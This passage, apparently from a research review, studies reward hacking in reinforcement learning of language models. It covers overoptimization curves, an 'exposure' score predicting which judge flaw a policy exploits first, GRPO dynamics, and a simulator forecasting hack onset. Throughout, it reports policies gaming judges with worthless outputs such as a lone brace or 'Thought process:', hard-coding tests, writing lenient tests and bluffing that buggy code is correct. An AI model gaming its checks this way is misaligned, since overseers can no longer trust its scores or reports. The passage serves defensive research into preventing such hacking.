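| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.44 | 3.9 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 50 | 2.5 |

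Doubling the bonus moves the peak from 25 nats to 3.9, while doubling the feature's spread moves it to 0.24. A feature that varies more makes up more of the proxy, takes less KL divergence to exaggerate, and does damage that grows with the square of the shift. The second and third rows have almost the same initial correlation, but the safe amount of optimization differs 16-fold, so correlation alone is not enough to judge a proxy.

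The last two rows show the effect of ρ. When the feature is positively correlated with quality, the true reward at first rises about 22% faster than in the first row, but it peaks earlier, at 17 nats instead of 25. A developer would therefore see better early progress with the proxy that fails sooner. A larger bonus can reverse the shift in the peak. With α at 2, raising ρ from 0 to 0.5 moves the peak later, from 3.9 to 9.0 nats, because the bonus already drives most of the feature's growth and the correlation mainly improves quality. With α at 2 and ρ at −0.5, the true reward falls from the first step.

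The Price equation also implies that, along this path, the true reward peaks exactly when its covariance with the proxy, measured on the policy's current responses, reaches zero. In the first row, the correlation falls from 0.70 at the start to 0.31 at 6 nats and zero at 25 nats. Scoring a small sample by hand during training, with several responses to each prompt, could therefore give some warning before the true reward starts to fall.

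Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't depend on normal distributions or on the form of the damage. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)] / *r*

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of distance that penalizes responses the base policy rarely gives much more heavily than KL divergence does. For the first row of the table, this guarantees an improvement only up to about 0.6 nats, although the true reward actually rises until 25. The guarantee is cautious because it has to cover the worst kind of error that a correlation of 0.70 allows.

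### Measured overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found the same curve, *ad* − *bd*², by experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with six billion parameters as the true reward, had it label pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on the labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized against each proxy, with either best-of-*n* sampling or PPO, and tracked both the proxy reward and the true reward. The true reward followed this curve under best-of-*n* sampling. They chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to 60,000.

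The KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each Gaussian peak can be converted to a number of sampled responses. The peak at 3.9 nats corresponds to choosing the best of about 130 responses, and the peak at 0.24 nats to the best of two or three. The peak at 25 nats would require about 200 billion responses, so nobody using best-of-*n* with that proxy would see the true reward fall.

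Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients much as the Gaussian model does. They attribute the shortfall in the initial slope to noise in the proxy, and prove that independent, normally distributed noise can't by itself make the true reward fall. They attribute most of the later decline to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned that longer answers are better, which was true in its training data but isn't true of very long answers. They also describe a case where length and quality share a cause, such as how informative an answer is, so that making an answer longer doesn't make it better.

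For reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better:

gain in true reward = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

This curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and then falls more gradually. PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* sampling for the same improvement, presumably because many of its changes to the policy were unrelated to reward. The location of a peak, measured in nats, therefore can't be carried over from one method to the other. The two methods looked much more alike when the true reward was plotted against the proxy reward instead.

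Without a KL penalty, KL divergence in these PPO runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew in proportion to training time. If the same held in the Gaussian model, the peak would come 2.5 times sooner if the bonus doubled and 10 times sooner if the feature's spread doubled. Both effects are much larger than the change in onset when CHERRL's bonus doubled from 0.5 to 1.0, which was at most 23%. However, the peak and the onset are different events, and the Gaussian model can't reproduce how a stock phrase spreads faster as it becomes common.

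Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, and the coefficients changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak reward. Policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, whereas Pan and colleagues saw abrupt phase transitions as network size increased. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

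The reinforcement learning formula also describes methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. In those experiments, smaller models and models with a tighter KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. The result for tighter budgets is expected under the Gaussian model, because changing length adds little KL divergence. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse.

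### More data and the same bias

A newer scaling law adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy trained on *M* comparisons with a KL budget of *K* nats can gain at most

σ × √(2 × min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *p* is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit, σ√(2*K*), is what the Gaussian model gives for a perfect proxy. The second limit comes from the data and rises very slowly. If *p* is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37%.

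The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-*n* sampling with up to 8,192 responses. The highest true reward that each proxy could reach grew in line with √(ln *M*), which explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, ln *M* fitted almost equally well, so the exact form is uncertain there, but the data clearly rule out growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL budget grow with ln(*pM*), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

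That advice assumes that the labels reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. The ideal proxy in the proof is the best estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Optimizing such an estimate can't lower the true reward on average, so the curve levels off instead of falling. A systematic bias in the labels breaks this assumption, and collecting more comparisons from the same judge only makes the proxy reproduce the bias more precisely. With 300,000 comparisons and *p* at 1, the rule gives a budget of roughly 12.6 nats. If the judge had the bias in the second row of the Gaussian table, the true reward would have peaked at 3.9 nats and lost almost two thirds of its gain by 12.6.

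## Exposure: which flaw in a judge is exploited first

Judges often accept several kinds of worthless answer, but a policy trained against such a judge usually exploits only one or two of them. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that testing a judge alone doesn't show whether a policy will exploit its flaws. They trained policies on maths problems, using as judges a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and a version of it trained further to recognize correct answers. The further-trained judge was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but after about 450 training steps the policy learned to fool it with answers as short as a lone opening brace. The original judge also accepted many worthless answers in direct tests, but the policy trained against it never exploited them.

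Huang and colleagues suspected that their policy was too weak to exploit the first judge. Lyu and colleagues propose a simpler reason. A direct test shows which worthless answers a judge accepts, but not how often the policy writes them, and GRPO can reinforce an answer only if the policy writes it and the judge rewards it. They therefore multiply the two rates:

exposure = starting propensity × false-positive rate

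Multiplying this by the 256 responses in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded responses of that kind per step at the start of training. All exposures below are in this unit.

Exposure combines bias strength with one kind of feature cost. If a judge pays 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, the average bonus for a worthless answer equals its false-positive rate. The starting propensity measures how rare the answer is. The two can point to different flaws, as they did in one run with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge:

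| Worthless answer | Starting propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.3 |
| The words "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.5 |

The policy exploited the brace first, with onset at step 40. It wrote the brace almost four times as often as "Thought process:", which gave the brace about three times the exposure. Testing the judge alone would have suggested that "Thought process:" was the greater danger.

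### Varying propensity separately from the judge

In ordinary training, the two factors can be hard to separate because a judge may favor the same formats as the policy. The untouched policy's propensities were also too low for an experiment. All 14 kinds of worthless answer would have had a combined exposure below 0.03, even if the judge accepted every one. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difficulty with coding problems, where Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for hacks.

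Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning. They took 2,000 correct answers that the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had written and replaced some with worthless ones. Thirteen of the 14 patterns came from Huang and colleagues. The last came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found that large open models used as judges accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 60 to 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues had noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed into such phrases, so policies can find at least this pattern without being fine-tuned on it first.

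Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers split the patterns at random into three groups and rotated the three doses among the groups to produce three starting policies. Every pattern received every dose once, an arrangement called a Latin square, so a pattern that judges often accept was no more likely to be common than one they always reject.

To measure the propensities before training, the researchers sampled 4,000 answers from each starting policy on each set of problems. They also tested each judge on 471 problems with the exact text used in fine-tuning, because a judge's false-positive rate for one version of a pattern could differ from its average for that pattern by up to 67 percentage points. The 4,000 answers are about 5% of what a training run generates, but they are enough to find any pattern common enough to be exploited first. If a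 pattern never appears among them, its exposure is at most about 0.19.

The study has 36 main runs of 300 steps each. The 24 core runs cover every combination of four judges, two sets of problems (easy and hard) and three starting policies. Nine more runs use three other judges on hard problems, and three controls use policies fine-tuned without any worthless answers. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty. One of the seven judges accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, while others accepted several on more than half. Size and recency were not enough to make a judge safe. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger judge released in 2026, rejected almost every pattern but accepted the lone brace on 84.7% of problems.

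The worthless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than any developer would knowingly allow. The runs can therefore show which of several flaws a policy exploits first, but not how often such flaws become available in normal training. The policy is also small, and the study tracks only known patterns. A larger policy might find a flaw whose exposure nobody had thought to compute.

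### Exposure picked every winner

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 main runs with worthless answers in the fine-tuning data. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure reached onset first. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five, it had neither.

A second measure, the AUROC, asks how well a score separates exploited patterns from unexploited ones across runs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the 24 core runs, the results were:

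| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 0.937 |
| Starting propensity | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers (lower accuracy counted as riskier) | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate does almost as well as exposure here because many of the comparisons are easy. They involve patterns that a judge never accepts, which both measures score near zero. Picking the winner among several patterns that the judge does accept is harder, and the gap between the two measures is much wider in those cases. The figure for accuracy is below 0.5 because the policies exploited some highly accurate judges, though four judges are too few to establish a trend.

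The results also offer an answer to Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original judge. Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against both judges on hard problems. All three exploited the fine-tuned judge, but only one exploited the original, and the highest exposure in that run was much higher than in the other two. Exposure can therefore produce the pattern that Huang and colleagues saw, but this doesn't rule out their own explanation, because their policy was larger and had no added worthless answers.

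The 12 successful predictions share three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Lyu and colleagues added six runs, each with its own starting policy and only two patterns in the fine-tuning data. Worthless answers made up 3 to 3.8% of the examples, much closer to the 1.2% share of cheating solutions that was enough in *Countdown-Code*. In each pair, one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. The table lists each pattern's propensity, false-positive rate and exposure, in that order, and the range in brackets is the 90% prediction window.

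| Pair | First pattern exploited | Other pattern | Predicted onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, run 1 | 2.1%, 61%, 3.3 | 0.6%, 90%, 1.4 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| A, run 2 | 2.2%, 61%, 3.4 | 0.4%, 90%, 0.9 | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| B, run 1 | 2.5%, 69%, 4.3 | 0.7%, 86%, 1.5 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| B, run 2 | 2.6%, 69%, 4.6 | 0.6%, 86%, 1.2 | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| C, run 1 | 1.4%, 90%, 3.2 | 1.9%, 30%, 1.4 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
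| C, run 2 | 1.6%, 90%, 3.7 | 2.0%, 30%, 1.6 | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Ranking the patterns by false-positive rate alone would have given the wrong answer in the first four runs, and ranking them by propensity alone would have done so in the last two. The researchers trained only policies for which the leading pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the next, so closer cases might be harder to predict. All six onsets fell inside the predicted windows, but the windows are wide, and every onset came earlier than the central prediction.

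If each of the nine starting policies counts as one test, exposure predicts all nine correctly, propensity four and the false-positive rate two. Exposure's advantage over the false-positive rate is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016), but its advantage over propensity is less certain (p = 0.063). The evidence also doesn't show that a plain product is the best way to combine the factors. In the main runs, giving log propensity anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the weight of the log false-positive rate would not change any of the predicted winners.

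The most direct test of whether propensity causes exploitation was inconclusive. Of the 112 combinations of run and pattern at each dose in the core runs, the policy exploited none at 0.3%, two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%. Exploitation rose with dose, as expected, but the trend's p-value was 0.056. All nine cases involved just four patterns, so even the strongest possible trend could not have given a p-value below 0.017. *Countdown-Code* provides firmer evidence of a causal effect.

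### What the timing implies

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Across the 12 winners, the best fit for the onset step *t* at exposure *x* was

ln *t* = 5.64 − 1.03 ln *x*, or about *t* = 281 / *x*^1.03

The slope of −1.03 means that doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halves the wait before onset. Lyu and colleagues suggest that onset needs a roughly fixed number of rewarded responses, which a pattern with twice the exposure collects in half the time. But that number varied widely, from 234 to 804 among the winners. They collected these responses at 1.2 to 2.6 times the initial rate because each pattern was already spreading.

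The two-option model gives a slope for each growth law to compare with this one. If a judge accepts a pattern 70% of the time, the pattern's share must rise by about seven points to meet the onset rule, which requires a five-point rise in accepted worthless answers. Raising the starting share from 1% to 4% then shortens the time to onset about fivefold under the plain policy gradient, a slope of −1.2, but only halves it under proportional selection, a slope of −0.5. The measured slope of −1.03 is closer to the plain gradient.

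That comparison varies only the starting share, but exposure in the experiment also varied with the false-positive rate. For a fairer check, Lyu and colleagues computed a waiting time for each pattern, of the kind that proportional selection predicts. This waiting time had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual onset, compared with −0.84 for exposure (negative because higher exposure means earlier onset). The difference favors the plain gradient, but 14 onsets, including two by second patterns, are too few to settle the matter.

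Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived the growth equation for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* and reached a similar law. In their model, the rate at which a kind of response spreads or declines contains the factor [*p*(1 − *p*)]², where *p* is its share of all responses. For a rare response this factor is close to *p*², so the wait before it becomes common is inversely proportional to its starting share. Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards changes the speed but not this relationship, as long as other responses keep the standard deviation roughly constant.

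The relationship may not carry over to other training setups. Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacked more often at the start could reach onset later than one that hacked less. The fit also doesn't cover very rare patterns. For an exposure of 0.03, the upper limit for the untouched policy, it gives an onset after roughly 11,000 steps, but no main-run winner had an exposure below 1.92, so this estimate extends the line about 70-fold beyond the data. It may explain why the three control runs showed nothing in 300 steps.

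### Why exploitation happened only on hard prompts

All 12 main runs in which the policy exploited a pattern used hard problems. The original policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts, and each easy problem five to seven times. The core runs contain 12 pairs that differ only in the set of problems. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened (p = 0.031 after correction for multiple tests). On easy problems, patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 did not spread.

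The judges weren't more lenient on hard problems, since they accepted about 14.7% of the worthless answers on both sets. But a reward was worth more there because fewer other answers earned one. Let *q* be the share of a group's eight responses that the judge accepts. Rewards are 1 or 0, so their mean is *q*, and an accepted response is 1 − *q* above it. The software that Lyu and colleagues used computes the standard deviation by dividing by seven instead of eight, which gives √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). The advantage of an accepted response is therefore

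(1 − *q*) / √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7) = √(7(1 − *q*)/(8*q*))

| Accepted responses in the group | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.47 |
| 2 of 8 | 1.62 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.94 |
| 6 of 8 | 0.54 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.35 |

In the first ten steps, the exploitable judges accepted 19 to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61 to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted worthless answer therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, about 2.6 times its advantage of 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. If each response to a hard problem has a 20% chance of acceptance, the judge rejects all seven other responses in the group about 21% of the time, and the update then reinforces only the worthless answer. At an acceptance rate of 64%, typical of the easy problems, this happens in fewer than one in a thousand groups.

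Division by the standard deviation accounts for only a small part of the difference. Without it, as in some versions of GRPO, the advantages would be about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones, which is still more than a twofold difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) finds that the division gives extra weight to prompts with very high or very low success rates. In a simulated training run, it improved performance on the hardest prompts, where the version without division stalled. The extra weight would help a policy learn from a rare correct answer or from a rare false positive.

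A 2.6-fold difference may seem too small to explain why exploitation disappeared entirely on easy problems. But it counts only the accepted attempts. When the judge rejects a worthless answer, the update pushes against it. Averaging over both outcomes, and leaving out the small correction for dividing by seven, gives

average advantage = (false-positive rate − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

A pattern becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other responses. The lone brace, for example, has a false-positive rate of 69%. If the judge accepts 21% of responses overall, the brace has an average advantage of about 1.2. If the judge accepts 64%, the advantage falls to 0.1. At that rate, any pattern with a false-positive rate below 64% would become less common.

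Lyu and colleagues multiply the average advantage by the starting propensity to get the expected-advantage score. Its AUROC on the core runs was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure. Nearly all the improvement came from the easy problems, where exposure alone gives many harmless patterns a high score. On the hard problems the two scores were almost equal, at 0.988 and 0.984, and both ranked every winner first in the main and two-pattern runs. The expected-advantage score was a secondary analysis outside the study's five main tests, but it has no fitted parameters that could inflate its performance.

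The easy and hard sets drew on two sources of problems in different proportions, which weakens the comparison. The gap in acceptance rates remained among problems from one source alone, but the researchers didn't train on such a set. The mechanism can't explain why Roth and colleagues saw models cheat more on harder puzzles, because those models received no further training.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the same comparison of average rewards in another setting. In one of their tasks, a model says whether a program is correct. The answer "correct" gets a fixed reward *b* without being checked. The answer "buggy" gets a reward *r* only if the model also gives an input on which the program fails. If the model finds such an input for a faulty program with probability *p*, "buggy" gets an average reward of *pr*. The model should learn to bluff by calling faulty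 programs correct if *b* is larger than *pr*, and to stay honest if *pr* is larger.

Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that began with *pr* above *b* ended in widespread bluffing. Some runs that began slightly below this threshold also stayed honest, because the model got better at finding bugs before bluffing had replaced its attempts. As a control, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start but nothing extra for improvement. Every control run below the threshold ended in bluffing. Predictions based on average rewards at the start can therefore be wrong when the two rewards are close and the policy is improving quickly at the real task.

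### Blocking one pattern

A developer who finds a flaw can add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four core runs with one pattern blocked, after recording which pattern they expected to win. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate and the original winner won again, so fixing the judge's worst flaw would not have helped.

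In the other two runs, they blocked the original winner. With the judge that Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned, the pattern with the next-highest exposure took its place. With the other judge, the pattern predicted to win never spread. Its false-positive rate was 30%, but the judge already accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses, so the pattern's average advantage was close to zero. The pattern that ranked third by exposure won instead. The expected-advantage score explains why the predicted pattern failed, but it ranked the actual winner second.

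Exposure therefore correctly predicted which flaw would be exploited first in three of the four runs, and the false-positive rate did so in none. This contrast is partly due to the researchers choosing runs in which the two scores disagreed, so the false-positive rate could be right only where exposure was wrong. For a developer, the more useful result may be that blocking the flaw that was originally exploited first delayed the first onset by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

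Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that the choice of patch can matter even when two patches remove equally many errors. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The checker accepted the correct answer to each problem and one wrong one, so it made the same number of errors in every run. In some runs each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, while in others many problems shared the same one.

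At the start, about 13% of the rewarded probability on an average problem belonged to wrong answers. After training, this was 2.5% when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer and 16% when all 64 problems shared one. The 16% figure is less certain, because the ten runs ranged from 2 to 56% and only half ended above the starting level. At a higher learning rate, all ten runs ended above it. The difference between shared and separate errors held at every learning rate where training was stable, but disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model's parameters.

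This happens because all problems update the same parameters. When the checker accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on all of them, and a rejection has the opposite effect. In a simplified case, Li and colleagues show that the answer spreads if the share of problems on which the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's overall acceptance rate. For a fixed text such as the lone brace, that share is the false-positive rate that Lyu and colleagues measure, so the two studies independently arrive at the same condition. Li and colleagues also compared patches that removed the same number of checker errors. Final accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points, depending on whether the patch blocked wrong answers that the model tended to repeat across problems.

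### When a second pattern takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it is unreliable once the first exploit has spread. Six of the runs had a second onset, and in each the second pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the first. In the run with the brace and "Thought process:", the judge accepted about 21% of all responses at the start, and the formula for average advantage gives "Thought process:" about 1.6 at that point. Once the brace fills most groups, the judge accepts about 69% of responses. The brace then has no advantage, but "Thought process:" still has about 0.4 because its false-positive rate is 86%. It can therefore keep replacing the brace, though more slowly.

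Exposure has limited use as a safety threshold. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 ever reached onset. The same cutoff correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with the three further judges. But in three of the two-pattern runs, the pattern that dominated the policy at the end had started with an exposure of only 0.9 to 1.5, so an auditor using this cutoff would have dismissed it.

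If the judge accepts two patterns equally often, Rad and colleagues' equations predict that the one more common at the start will eventually displace the other. If it accepts the rarer one more often, the rarer one should eventually take over in theory, but this can take a very long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives an example with three options. When the best option starts at 5% and a slightly worse one at 1%, training gets close to the best option within 100 iterations. When the two percentages are swapped, training first moves towards the worse option and takes more than 7,000 iterations to leave it.

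A 300-step run can therefore end before a takeover begins. An auditor could look for a takeover by remeasuring the propensities during training and comparing each false-positive rate with the judge's current acceptance rate.

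## Forecasting onset before a training run

Exposure predicts which known flaw in a judge a policy will exploit first, but developers also have to choose a training recipe, which includes the starting policy, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate. If they could predict when hacking would begin under several recipes, they could pick the one that leaves the most time for learning before it does. Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that predicts this onset without running the recipes. It works only for hacks that a program can recognize, because it learns from runs in which every response has a label.

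### How the simulator works

For each training prompt, SimHack stores only the probabilities that the policy's response will be correct, a hack or something else, and it ignores the policy's parameters. Deng and colleagues estimated the initial probabilities by sampling the starting policy 1,024 times on each of 992 LeetCode problems.

At each simulated step, SimHack takes the prompts that the recipe schedules, usually 16, and draws 16 responses to each from the stored probabilities. It converts their rewards to group-normalized advantages, as GRPO does, and uses these to update the stored probabilities before the next step.

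The update changes the log-odds of a correct response and of a hack, relative to "something else". Suppose that 30% of the responses to a problem are correct, 1% are hacks and 69% are something else, and the update adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a correct response and 0.5 to those of a hack. SimHack multiplies 30% by e^0.1 and 1% by e^0.5, leaves 69% unchanged, and rescales the three numbers to add up to 100%. After the update, 31.9% of the responses are correct and 1.6% are hacks.

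If Δ is the total change in one of these log-odds since the start, then, leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time,

next change in Δ = learning rate × (*A*Δ + *b*)

SimHack computes *A* and *b* from the responses in the current step. The term *b* pushes the log-odds up or down directly, while *A* strengthens or weakens the change so far. Both can also change the log-odds for problems outside the current step. Each step uses 16 of the 992 problems, so each problem comes up only about once every 62 steps, and much of the change in how the policy answers it has to come from training on others. For each problem, SimHack learns how strongly the responses to it influence other problems and how strongly other problems influence it. It fits these values by maximizing the probability of the responses in a few real reference runs.

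The draws are random, so repeated simulations of one recipe give different onsets. Deng and colleagues simulate each recipe 100 times and use the whole distribution of onsets.

### Predicting a larger policy from a smaller one

The dataset contains 325 real training runs with 33 recipes, which produced 19.3 million responses and took about 9,000 hours on A100 processors. In 305 of the runs, the policy could earn full reward by writing its own lenient test. In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for the simplest code that would pass them, so the policy could hard-code their answers.

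In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter policy, all with the same recipe. They then predicted onset for a 4-billion-parameter policy under eight recipes, and trained that policy ten times with each. For comparison, they used five of the ten runs with each recipe to predict the other five.

| | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
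| Loss for the early-onset estimate | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The early-onset estimate is the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. Its loss function penalizes a late estimate four times as heavily as an early one, which suits a developer who wants to stop before hacking starts. On this measure, SimHack's estimates were barely better than those from five real runs.

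A simulation can forecast onset more accurately than real runs because onset varies so much by chance. The median of five real runs is a noisy estimate, while SimHack can average over 100 simulations. With enough real runs, their median would presumably be the more accurate forecast.

Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which uses a lower learning rate. Its runs probably never reached 50% hacking and so were counted as reaching onset at the last step, which both methods predicted. Without this recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. SimHack has the smaller error in six of the remaining seven recipes.

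The ten small reference runs took about 133 processor-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger policy, so they save processor time overall once they replace about three large runs. This comparison excludes the initial sampling, which produced about a million responses, roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger policy. Developers can reuse those responses for every recipe with the same starting policy, but Deng and colleagues don't report how much processor time the sampling took or whether fewer responses would be enough.

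The error figures cover only the first loophole, and Deng and colleagues made every prediction using the same pool of problems and the same model family, Qwen 3. Another family could behave differently. EleutherAI found that fine-tuning on hacks carried over to new coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

### Changing the recipe

Sampling more responses per prompt can make onset happen at an earlier step. If 1% of responses to a prompt are hacks, a group of 16 contains at least one hack 15% of the time, and a group of 64 does so 47% of the time. But a step with 64 responses per prompt generates four times as many responses as a step with 16, so a run can reach onset in fewer steps and still have generated more responses.

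A lower learning rate delays onset. In the two-option model, lowering it from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, as in the recipe with zero error, would make the time to onset 2.3 times as long. A lower rate also slows honest learning, so the policy may be no better at the task when hacking begins.

Developers can delay hacking by changing the order of the prompts, without simply slowing all learning. Putting easy prompts first tended to make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues designed several other orders by hand, simulated them, and trained real policies with the four most promising. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders. Accuracy before onset was only 4.7% higher in relative terms, even though the policies had trained for almost twice as long.

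Across all eight orders, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. The comparison doesn't show how much of the delay came from using the simulator, because people had already designed the candidates to delay hacking, and Deng and colleagues report no real runs for the designs they rejected.

### Does the starting rate predict onset?

Deng and colleagues found that a policy that hacks more at the start can reach onset later than one that hacks less. But in each of Lyu and colleagues' 12 main runs with exploitation, the pattern with the highest exposure reached onset first. The results may differ because patterns within a run share a learning rate, prompts and competing responses, while training recipes can differ in all of these.

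If that is right, exposure should also predict exploitation across runs with similar recipes. Lyu and colleagues tested how well the highest exposure in each run predicted whether the policy would exploit anything. The AUROC was 0.865 across 33 runs on easy and hard problems, and 0.981 across the 21 runs on hard problems. Exposure can therefore be used to compare runs as well as patterns, but it predicts exploitation less well when the difficulty of the problems varies.

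Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), which Deng and colleagues cite for the link between initial frequency and onset, provides a second test. In its experiments, a one-billion-parameter model wrote short texts and earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. In one set, the model always wrote a story about an ancient forest, and only the rewarded word changed.

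| Rewarded word | Share of responses at the start | Steps until half of responses had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

Rarer words took longer, as expected. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100, which supports Prime Intellect's conclusion that rarity delays a hack without preventing it. The exact relationship is less certain, because all six percentages match whole counts out of 640 responses, which would mean that the three rarest words appeared only three times, twice and once. Feature cost may also have added to the delay for "Tuesday", since the word fits a forest story badly and the policy changed its stories to include it.

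These runs also complicate the case for the plain policy gradient. "Midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" but took only 1.6 times as long. The two-option model predicts a ratio of 4.3 under the plain gradient and 1.7 under proportional selection. But the wait grew more steeply with rarity among the rarer words, so neither version of the model fits the whole table. There was also only one run per word.

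In another set of experiments, the rewarded word was always "silver" and the prompts stayed the same. Only the scoring of the visible task changed, so the word's starting frequency was the same in every run.

| Scoring rule for the visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses had "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Pass the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
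| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The bonus spread fastest when the task was impossible and slowest when the policy could gradually improve at it. Group normalization would produce this pattern, because even a small bonus gives a large advantage when every response gets the same visible score. Chance could explain the smaller gaps in the table, but probably not the twofold difference between the first row and the last.

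Together, the two sets support the reconciliation. Starting frequency largely predicted the order of onset when the recipe was fixed, but changing the recipe at the same starting frequency changed onset by a factor of two.

Starting frequency can still mislead within a single run. With Deng and colleagues' second loophole, most early responses that passed only the example tests were ordinary wrong programs. Deliberate hard-coding was much rarer but came to dominate. A wrong program that happens to pass may be useful for only one problem, while hard-coding works wherever the prompt shows examples, so training on one problem can reinforce it on many others. Exposure is easier to apply to a fixed text, such as a lone brace, that the policy can repeat on every problem.

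### Hacks too rare to count

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt in a sample is to produce an unwanted behavior, then extrapolates how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. When it used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts could reveal a hack worth investigating, but they are too imprecise to predict when onset will occur, because under the plain gradient a tenfold error in a rare hack's starting share produces roughly a tenfold error in the predicted time to onset. The method also forecasts the behavior of a fixed model, while training changes the policy.

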